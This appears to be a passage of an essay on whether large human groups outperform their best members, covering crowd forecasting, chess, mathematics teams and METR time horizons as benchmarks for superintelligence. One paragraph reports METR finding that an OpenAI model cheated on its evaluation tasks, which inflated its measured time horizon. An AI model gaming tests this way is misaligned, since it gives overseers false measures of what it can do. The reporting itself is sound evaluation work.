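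Luck gives large groups an advantage that the table leaves out. Suppose the best researcher in a field has a 5% chance of solving a problem this year, and a hundred slightly weaker researchers each have a 3% chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 101 succeeds is about 95%, even though a single person will supply the solution. The advantage shrinks if everyone tries the same approach, because they will tend to fail together.

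The group also has to recognise the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck distinguish problems with a eureka effect, where the solution is obvious once somebody proposes it, from problems where a group may reject its best member's proposal. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is close to the first kind. A business strategy is closer to the second, so humanity may not follow the best strategy even if someone has it.

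### When contributions add up

On an additive task, humanity's potential output grows in proportion to the number of people. Suppose the average person can transcribe 40 pages a day, with an SD of 8 pages. The best transcriber alive, 6.4 SDs above average, would manage about 91. All 8 billion people together would manage 320 billion, or 3.5 billion times as many. An AI that transcribed 100 pages a day would beat every individual but make no noticeable difference to the total.

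Steiner also distinguished tasks that reward quantity from tasks that reward quality. Additive tasks usually reward quantity, and disjunctive tasks usually reward quality. Transcription is additive, so an AI with only ordinary ability could match eight billion transcribers by running billions of copies, if there were enough computers.

Contributions don't always add up fully, even when quantity is the goal. A brainstorming group's score is the number of different ideas it produces, so an idea that fifty people have counts once. As the group grows, more of each new participant's ideas are already on the list.

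### When judgements average out

Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel out. If one person guesses too high and another too low, the average is closer to the truth than at least one of them. But people who read the same news, studied the same textbooks or rely on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove those.

Suppose n people estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero and each has variance σ², the square of the SD. Any two people's errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

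σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the typical error of the average (its SD) never falls below σ√ρ, however many people take part. The table shows this error when each person's own typical error is 10.

| People | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
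| 8 billion | 0.0001 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

If people's errors were unrelated, the average of everyone's estimates would be almost perfect, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would be less than a quarter better than one typical person's estimate. A single expert with a typical error of 7 would then beat the average.

This limit can also be expressed as the number of independent people a group is equivalent to. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on this number tend to be "remarkably low". When every pair of people has the same positive correlation ρ, n people are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, eight billion people are equivalent to about three independent people.

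Experts often agree closely. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists studies in which correlations between experts ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. It also describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. If their errors were equally correlated, the thirteen would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. But experts can agree because they are all right, so the errors may be less correlated than the forecasts, and the group may be worth more than 1.6.

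The formula also assumes that people are right on average. If everyone overestimates a quantity by 5, so does the average, whatever the correlation.

One remedy is to add people who think differently. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows mathematically that a crowd gains most when its members' errors tend to go in opposite directions. A less skilled person with an unusual perspective can therefore improve a crowd more than another expert who agrees with everyone else. Humanity's advantage on these tasks comes more from its variety than its size. Shared errors also limit the gain from combining AI models, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that more capable language models make more similar errors.

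Whether the average beats the best individual depends on whether that individual is picked before or after the answer is known. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a weighted average is almost always better than relying on the best member, unless it is certain who that is. The best individual picked afterwards usually does better than the crowd. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that the crowd's estimate beat every individual in fewer than 2% of forecasts. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports an experiment in which people guessed the number of sweets in a jar. The average guess was off by 16.5% and the winning guess by 0.9%.

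The winner of a guessing game is partly lucky, and few winners would win again the next day. A top-expert baseline is therefore much harder to beat if it uses the guess that turned out best than if it uses the guess of the person with the best prior record. Only the second baseline fairly measures what one human can do, because nobody knows in advance who will win.

### When one failure spoils the result

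Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. He named the model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. If mistakes are independent, multiplying the chances of success for each task gives the chance that they all succeed. In an example from Collins (2013), *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development*, a process has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, so the whole process succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599).

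Small differences in skill become large differences in results when a task has many steps that must all succeed. A process with 100 steps would succeed about 0.6% of the time if each step had a 95% chance of success, and 37% of the time if each had a 99% chance. A team of people who rarely make mistakes can therefore complete projects that are practically impossible for a slightly weaker team of any size.

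Adding people can make a group worse at a task if every member has to succeed. For example, a larger roped climbing party is more likely to include somebody very slow. Humanity could avoid this by sending only its best climber, so the humanity baseline would again equal the top-expert baseline.

A group can do much better than any one member when the steps of a process call for different skills and people can divide them. Suppose a process has ten steps, and each expert succeeds 95% of the time at the step they trained for and 60% of the time at each of the others. One expert working alone would complete the process about 1% of the time, while ten experts, each doing the step they trained for, would complete it about 60% of the time.

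Extra people can also act as backups. If a second specialist independently attempts each step and it is obvious which attempt worked, a step fails only when both specialists fail, 0.25% of the time. The whole process then succeeds about 97.5% of the time. Kremer rules this out by assuming that two mediocre chefs or advertising copywriters can't replace one good one. His assumption is reasonable when nobody can spot a mistake until the product fails, but too pessimistic when checking is easy.

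In a variant of the model, workers do the steps in order and stop working on anything defective. The most skilled people should then do the last steps, because a late mistake wastes the most work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and most of the figure.

An AI can therefore outperform experts on most steps and still do worse than a team of them. An AI that never failed at nine of the ten steps but failed half the time at the tenth would complete the process 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten experts. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar argument about economic growth. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth can't speed up much, the paper argues, until AI takes over the vast majority of such weak links.

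Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks even while they slow the benefits, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. A hacker attacking a financial system needs to find only one way in, while its defenders have to secure all of them. An AI with a narrow range of skills could therefore cause harm that all of humanity struggled to prevent, long before it could match humanity at building anything complicated.

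### What large groups lose

People who work together have to spend time coordinating. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a number that rises much faster than the group's size, according to the encyclopedia entry *Group Size*. Ten people form 45 pairs, a thousand form 499,500, and eight billion form about 32 billion billion.

If everyone has to talk to everyone else, coordination soon takes up too much time. Suppose each pair needs one minute a week and people work 40 hours. In a group of ten, each person spends nine minutes a week on coordination. At about 1,200 people, coordination takes half of everyone's time, and the group does as much useful work as 600 people who spend no time coordinating. No larger group can do more, because each additional person takes up more of the others' time than they contribute. At about 2,400 people, coordination takes up all 40 hours.

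Organisations avoid this with hierarchies and written rules. If everyone in a group of a thousand except the person at the top reports to one manager, there are only 999 links to maintain. But information has to pass through several people, each of whom may drop or distort part of it. A hierarchy of eight billion people, with ten people reporting to each manager, would have ten links between the bottom and the top.

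Coordination can reduce people's output even on a simple physical task. According to Ingham et al. (1974), Max Ringelmann found in early research that people in groups of eight worked at 49% of their average individual ability, so eight people did the work of about four.

Researchers working in parallel also duplicate one another's work. Growth economists often treat research output as proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, and a thousand equally skilled researchers produce 32 times as much as one. Eight billion would produce about 89,000 times as much as one if λ is 0.5, and about 27 million times if λ is 0.75.

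Nobody has measured λ at anything near the scale of all humanity, so the estimate of how far humanity exceeds one researcher varies by a factor of 300 between two plausible values of λ. This is one reason the humanity baseline is so uncertain.

In this model, adding years doesn't have the same diminishing returns as adding people. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred researchers working for ten years achieve about three times as much as a thousand working for one year, although both groups put in a thousand years of work. Some work also can't go faster with more people, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

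A deadline can therefore matter more than the number of people. At a λ of 0.5, eight billion equally skilled people would need about six days to match an organised group of 20,000 experts working for ten years, like the one in Genewein and colleagues' definition. If humanity had only an afternoon, the experts with their ten years would be a much harder baseline to beat.

### Knowledge that no one person holds

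Some tasks require more knowledge than anyone can learn in a lifetime. As a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything to it, so they either study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. Suppose a project draws on twenty fields that each take ten years to master. One person would need 200 years of training, or about 67 if they learned three times as quickly, while twenty specialists could train at the same time and start after ten years.

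The best individual is a weak baseline for such projects because no individual is good at them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three inhabitants of the invented world, face a project that combines a proof, a diagnosis, a program and a contract, and is only as good as its worst part. Ana and Ben would each score 30 alone, and Chloe 35. The earlier AI, with 70 on every part, would score 70, twice the best individual's score. But if each person did the parts they were best at, they would together score 75 and beat the AI.

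An AI with good knowledge of every field could therefore pass the top-expert baseline on broad projects before narrow ones. It would also avoid much of the coordination that specialists need, because it wouldn't have to explain one field to a colleague from another. This advantage disappears if the project depends on the very best work in each field, because a merely good generalist couldn't match the specialists.

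### How far humanity exceeds the top expert

Most real projects mix these structures. Developing a vaccine may depend on one person's idea, trial data from thousands of people, a panel's judgement about the dose and a production line where every step has to work. Collins thinks modern growth comes mainly from people who have great ideas, rather than from people who avoid mistakes. If that is right, the best individuals matter more to progress than Kremer's model implies, although ideas can spread and build on one another in a large group.

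The table compares all eight billion people with the best individual at the same task. Its figures come from the examples above, so they illustrate how tasks differ and are not measurements of any real task.

| Task structure | Example | How far humanity exceeds the top expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer counts, little luck | Answering a quiz question | Not at all |
| Best answer counts, much luck | Solving a research problem this year | From a 5% chance of success to 95% or more |
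| Judgements average out | Forecasting sales | Slightly if people share errors, greatly if their errors are unrelated |
| Contributions add up | Transcribing pages | About 3.5 billion times as much output |
| Parallel research | Exploring many possible drugs | Up to about 89,000 times as much output at a λ of 0.5, less whatever advantage the top expert has over a typical researcher |
| Everyone must succeed at the same thing | Climbing a mountain on one rope | Not at all |
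| Every specialised step must succeed | Building a space shuttle | From a 1% chance of success to 60%, or 97.5% with a backup for each step |
| Knowledge exceeds one lifetime | A project that draws on twenty fields | Humanity can finish and the expert can't |

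## How do groups perform against the best individuals?

Chess allows a fairly direct comparison between a group and an individual because both sides face the same positions, the result is clear, and the players' ratings show how strong the group's best members are.

### Crowds against chess champions

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They played Black, making about one move a day, and chose each move by vote, with the most popular option winning. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of online voters. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft set up a forum where voters could discuss moves and recruited four strong teenage players to recommend them.

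Kasparov beat the crowd after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game. The crowd's tenth move, which Kasparov praised, was new to recorded chess. It came from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who was then the US women's champion. She spent far more time on the forum than the other advisers, and kept a public tree of moves, replies and refutations so that people didn't waste time on lines already ruled out. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

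Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, treats the game as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any member. He credits Krush's coordination. Stronger players than Krush gave advice, but they knew less about what everyone else had found. The crowd's size mattered less. Typically just over 5,000 people voted on a move, and on one occasion 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Weak players did little harm as long as they scattered their votes over many bad moves and the informed voters agreed on one or two good ones.

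The crowd eventually lost because it picked the wrong member's answer. Endgame databases later showed that the position was still a draw after the crowd's 50th move. On move 54, three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters followed Krush, whose move lost. Physics Today's *Reinventing Discovery*, a review of Nielsen's later book, instead attributes the loss to tampering with the vote on move 51. But Microsoft said that ballot-stuffing had mattered only on move 59, and the databases show that move 51 didn't lose the game.

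How much the group added is harder to judge. A tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay estimated that Kasparov was 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who was sending her ideas. Under the usual rating formula, a player as far below Kasparov as Krush would score 9% to 15% against him on average. The World Team reached a drawn endgame against him, so it seems to have played well above Krush's rating.

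But those ratings come from games in which players have a few hours and can't try out moves on a board. The same commenter argued that a day per move shrinks any champion's lead, because weaker players can look up openings and test variations. He thought that three grandmasters conferring at that pace would be favourites against Kasparov, with or without thousands of voters. Kasparov also had help from two advisers and a chess program, and he read the crowd's forum during the game. Nobody tested how Krush would have done alone at the same pace, so we can't tell how much the crowd helped and how much the extra time did.

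Crowds have since had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, beat about 70,000 people in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*). Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, beat a crowd of fellow Norwegians in 2014, but in 2025 he drew against more than 143,000 people in a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The crowd had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Voters' mistakes can concentrate on a single move. On move 5, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes.

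Against players at the top of the game, these crowds have one draw and four losses. Five games are too few for a precise measurement, but they don't suggest that tens of thousands of people are much better at chess than the best person. Adding people also doesn't help a group without a strong member. In the most famous consultation game, held in Paris in 1858, a duke and a count played as a team against the American Paul Morphy and lost in 17 moves.

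### Teams of mathematicians

Mathematics suits groups better because a wrong answer is easier to expose. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest the research organisation held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2025, using problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, many with doctorates or working towards one, competed in eight teams of four or five. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the same problems.

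| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4 to 5 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| Solved by at least one team | 8 | 35% |

The AI beat the average team, narrowly lost to the best one, and was well behind all the teams combined. It solved no problem that every human team had missed. Whether AI seems to have overtaken human mathematicians therefore depends on whether the baseline is the average team or all the teams combined.

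Between them, the eight teams solved 35% of the problems, only a third more than the best team solved alone. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, together they would have solved about 81%. The pooled score was lower because the teams mostly solved the same problems and got stuck on the same ones.

Epoch AI estimates that a fair human baseline for the contest is 20% to 30%. It considers the average score too low because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields, and the pooled score too generous because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the AI one. Adjusting for the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark raises the estimate to 30% to 50%, but the adjustment is unreliable because the same method predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, and it scored 19%.

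The human teams would probably have done better with more time. The AI took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while contestants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. No one competed alone in Epoch AI's contest, so we can compare the teams with the AI and with one another, but not with their own best members.

The result is long out of date as a measure of AI. LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 47.6% on FrontierMath, near the top of the human range. By September 2026 the newer GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The human scores are still useful because they are one of the few measurements of how several strong teams perform on the same hard problems.

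The Polymath project is a test of open collaboration over weeks and months. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether large numbers of mathematicians could solve a problem together in public. He chose the problem of finding a new, more elementary proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved in 1991 with advanced methods. Roughly, the theorem states that if somebody marks a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board, however small, the marked squares must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. After about five weeks and 800 comments from 27 people, Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded, and it later published the proof under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath.

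That was quick, but the contributors included the Fields medallists Gowers and Terence Tao, and nobody knows how long either would have needed alone. A later project is a better comparison because individuals and the group took turns improving the same result. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group organised by Tao refined his method and cut the figure to 4,680. James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, then cut it to 600 with a different method. Tao had the same idea independently. Maynard joined the group, which used the new method to reach 246.

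The group was very good at improving a known method, and cut Zhang's figure by a factor of about 15,000. But both of the new methods came from people working alone. One young mathematician's better idea gave a stronger result than the group's months of refinement, and he stayed ahead until the group adopted his idea.

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited in place of what came before it, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. This is a correlation, and citations are a rough guide to originality. Large teams may take on projects that need many people, and those projects often have a settled plan.

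### Forecasting crowds

Forecasting has the best data on how groups compare with individuals, because thousands of people answer the same questions and the outcomes show who was right. Metaculus combines everyone's predictions into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Community Prediction has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016, so at most nine people have beaten it in any such period.

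As with guessing the number of sweets in a jar, though, the winners are hard to pick in advance. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions. Only two of the top ten in the spring 2026 cup were in the top ten again partway through the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

However, selecting people carefully over a longer period does work. Metaculus also employs a few Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records, and they are clearly more accurate than the Community Prediction, which draws on a much larger crowd.

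AI forecasters show the same effect. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten Pros and hundreds of AI programs, or bots, forecast the same events. The Pros work as a real team, seeing and discussing one another's forecasts. Metaculus picks its team of ten bots by their results on separate questions, to avoid rewarding lucky bots. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave the event. A score of zero means they did equally well.

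| Bots, 2026 | Average score against the Pros | If the Pros had given 50% to an event that happened, the bots would have given it |
|---|---|---|
| Best single bot, spring | −4.51 | 47.8% |
| Teams of two to ten, spring | about −2 | about 49% |
| Top ten, summer | −0.26 | 49.9% |
| All 274 bots, summer | −12.08 | 44.3% |

A small team of good bots did somewhat better than the best bot, although the difference was small enough to be noise. Adding the weaker bots made the team much worse. Taking the median limits the effect of a few wild forecasts, but it can't make up for most of the group being mediocre.

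The ten best bots and the ten Pros now score too closely to tell apart. In spring 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which corresponds to giving 41% where the Pros gave 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published by Metaculus on 1 December, puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

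This is among the best evidence that AI can match a cooperating group of experts, because Metaculus selected the team of Pros in advance and the questions are new. But the group has only ten people and three days per question.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, whose human baseline is the median prediction of several superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from this baseline, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That was about four months earlier than the central estimate for parity in the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet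 on events.

Some people think the median forecast of a crowd is too hard a baseline for an AI, and others think it is too easy. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing one AI's forecast with a crowd's median is unfair. The objection has weakened because Cassi's system combines several models, which makes it a small crowd itself.

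Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the benchmark underrates people. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered in 2024 under time pressure and without teams, with about eight people per question. Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism is fair if the aim is to measure the best an organised group can do.

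Prediction markets may be even harder to beat. A market price combines the views of everyone who bets, giving more weight to those who bet more. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions and found none reliably more accurate than the market price they had been given. The superforecaster median and Cassi's system came closest. The price is hard to beat partly because forecasters can easily copy it, and Good Judgment notes that some models do.

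In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes Astral Codex Ten, goes further than the Metaculus results and holds that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. On 20 August, a bot led the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. Shortly afterwards, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) gave up his earlier view that AI couldn't compete with the best people, though he still regards such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

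The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people in teams, because much of the remaining uncertainty is pure chance. If they are right, good experts, good teams and good AI will all forecast about equally well, and the choice between baselines will hardly matter for this task. Alexander expects an answer within the next year or two.

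### When a group beats its best member

Laboratory experiments can compare a group with the best individual more directly, because researchers can give the same problem to people working alone and together. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues did this in 2006 with code-breaking puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit. Groups of three, four or five solved the puzzles in fewer steps than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals. These puzzles suit groups unusually well, since members can propose different strategies and anyone can check whether an answer fits.

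Groups do much worse when no one can easily check the answer and each member knows something different. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split the information so that the best candidate looked worse to each member, most groups chose wrongly, although they could have found the right answer by sharing what they knew. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. A 2012 review of 65 such studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with split information were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with all of it.

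Some groups may be better than others at working together in general. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variation in scores. It was only weakly related to members' average intelligence or to that of the smartest member. It was more strongly related to how evenly members took turns to speak and how well they read emotions in photographs of people's eyes.

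Other researchers have disputed both parts of this finding. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and concluded that the evidence for a single general factor was weak. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking made no difference. Woolley and several co-authors replied in 2021 with a much larger analysis of 1,356 groups, which again found a general factor. How members worked together predicted that factor better than their individual skill did.

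The dispute is about why some groups outperform others, not whether a group outperforms its best member. A group could score high on collective intelligence and still perform worse than a brilliant individual. The dispute still matters for the organised-group baseline. If Woolley is right, a well-run group of ordinary experts could set a higher baseline than a badly run group of outstanding ones. If Bates and Gupta are right, the surest way to raise the baseline is to recruit cleverer people.

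Groups beat their best member most reliably when members bring different ideas and can recognise a good one, as in mathematics and code-breaking. The gain is often modest. All eight FrontierMath teams together solved a third more problems than the best team. In forecasting, a few good forecasters combined do slightly better than the best of them, and a large unselected crowd does worse than a selected few. When people must agree on a judgement that nobody can check, a group can easily do worse than its best member alone.

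Groups gain most over the best individuals by dividing work that is too big for one person. Polymath's refinement of Zhang's method relied partly on this division of labor, and big experiments depend on it entirely. The 2015 paper that combined two teams' measurements of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors, and no physicist could have built and run the detectors alone.

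## What would it take to outperform a large organisation of experts?

Genewein and colleagues set the most explicit group baseline, which is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence has to beat them reliably on virtually every kind of task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of 30,000 would be six times the size of the group that signed the Higgs boson paper.

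### Why the definition has so many conditions

The group can be any size, including one, so the standard is never lower than the best individual's performance. Without this rule, an AI could pass by beating a committee that had rejected its best member's answer. A lone expert would still have ten years for one problem, whereas the FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems.

The technology condition exists because people do better work with better tools, so a baseline made of people rises as tools improve. It can rise quickly. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task, but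 a baseline of "experts with AI help" would have risen considerably between those two models.

Starting from 2010 also stops the experts from building a superintelligence and handing it the task. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years wouldn't be long enough. Far more than 30,000 people worked on computing between 2010 and 2020 and none of them built a superintelligence, which gives this view some support. The definition doesn't specify whether the experts may invent better tools along the way. If they may, 2010 technology is only their starting point, and they are somewhat harder to outperform than they first appear.

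The 2010 limit also gives the AI a head start, because a model trained in 2026 has learned from sixteen years of research that the experts have never seen. Biologists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as a programmable gene-editing tool. An AI that suggested CRISPR to correct a mutation would beat a group that had to discover the technique first, but the credit would belong to the people who discovered it.

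The speed condition fits the paper's list of advantages that computers have over brains, which includes faster processing, larger working memory and perfect copying. An AI that worked at the experts' pace would only match a large organisation, while one that worked ten times faster could get through a decade of a field's research every year. On short software tasks, AI agents may already be close to the required speed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less information.

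Some work, such as a five-year clinical trial, can't go ten times faster however clever the AI is. The definition covers only "virtually all" tasks, which leaves room for a few exceptions like this. The definition also sets no limit on cost, so an AI that needed a trillion dollars of computing to beat the experts would still qualify.

### From a week to 300,000 years

Thirty thousand people working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years, while the longest tasks that AI agents now complete take one person about a week.

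The second figure comes from METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent may need much less time to do them.

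METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A year earlier, Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about five hours.

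Dividing 300,000 years by one week gives a misleading answer, because METR doesn't add up work that people could do in parallel. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The gap between today's agents and the organisation therefore depends on how much of the organisation's work must be done in sequence.

Suppose a working year has 50 weeks and the project splits entirely into independent week-long pieces. The project is then 15 million separate tasks, and an AI with a one-week horizon can already attempt every one of them. Enough copies might finish the job, provided somebody could tell which pieces had succeeded.

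If none of the work can be divided, the other 29,999 people add nothing and one expert could do it in ten years, or 500 weeks. Getting from one week to 500 takes nine doublings, or about two years and eight months at the current rate.

Most research is probably somewhere in between. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers (a λ of 0.5), 30,000 people produce 173 times as much as one. A single expert would then need about 1,700 years to do what the organisation does in ten. That is a little over sixteen doublings, or almost five years.

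These conversions assume that the doubling continues far beyond any task METR has tested. They also start from a 50% chance of success, while the definition requires the AI to win reliably. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent should succeed four times out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026, and the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. At the current doubling rate, requiring 80% success adds seven months to a year.

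Equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take between a week and ten years.

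The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is a little over one doubling, so it matters far less than the choice between nine doublings and sixteen.

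Cheating causes larger errors in time-horizon estimates. In a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Metavert puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves out those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success.

### Work that is harder to check

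A ten-year project needs people who decide what to try next, and AI is weakest at this judgement. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains.

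METR's November update included a few tests of judgement. In one, METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models. They found none of the designs good enough to use, although METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With so few judgement tasks, it is hard to predict how fast AI will improve at them.

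Agents also do worse on the everyday work of a company than on METR's software tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in that time. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, and the organisation in the definition would have ten years to build up that knowledge.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate this gap. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead, and some tasks in the company data may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and Naam finds that the horizon on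 real work is growing much more slowly than the chart implies.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly reports that Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Matching one employee at one research organisation is a far lower bar than outperforming 30,000 experts.

### When adding people no longer helps

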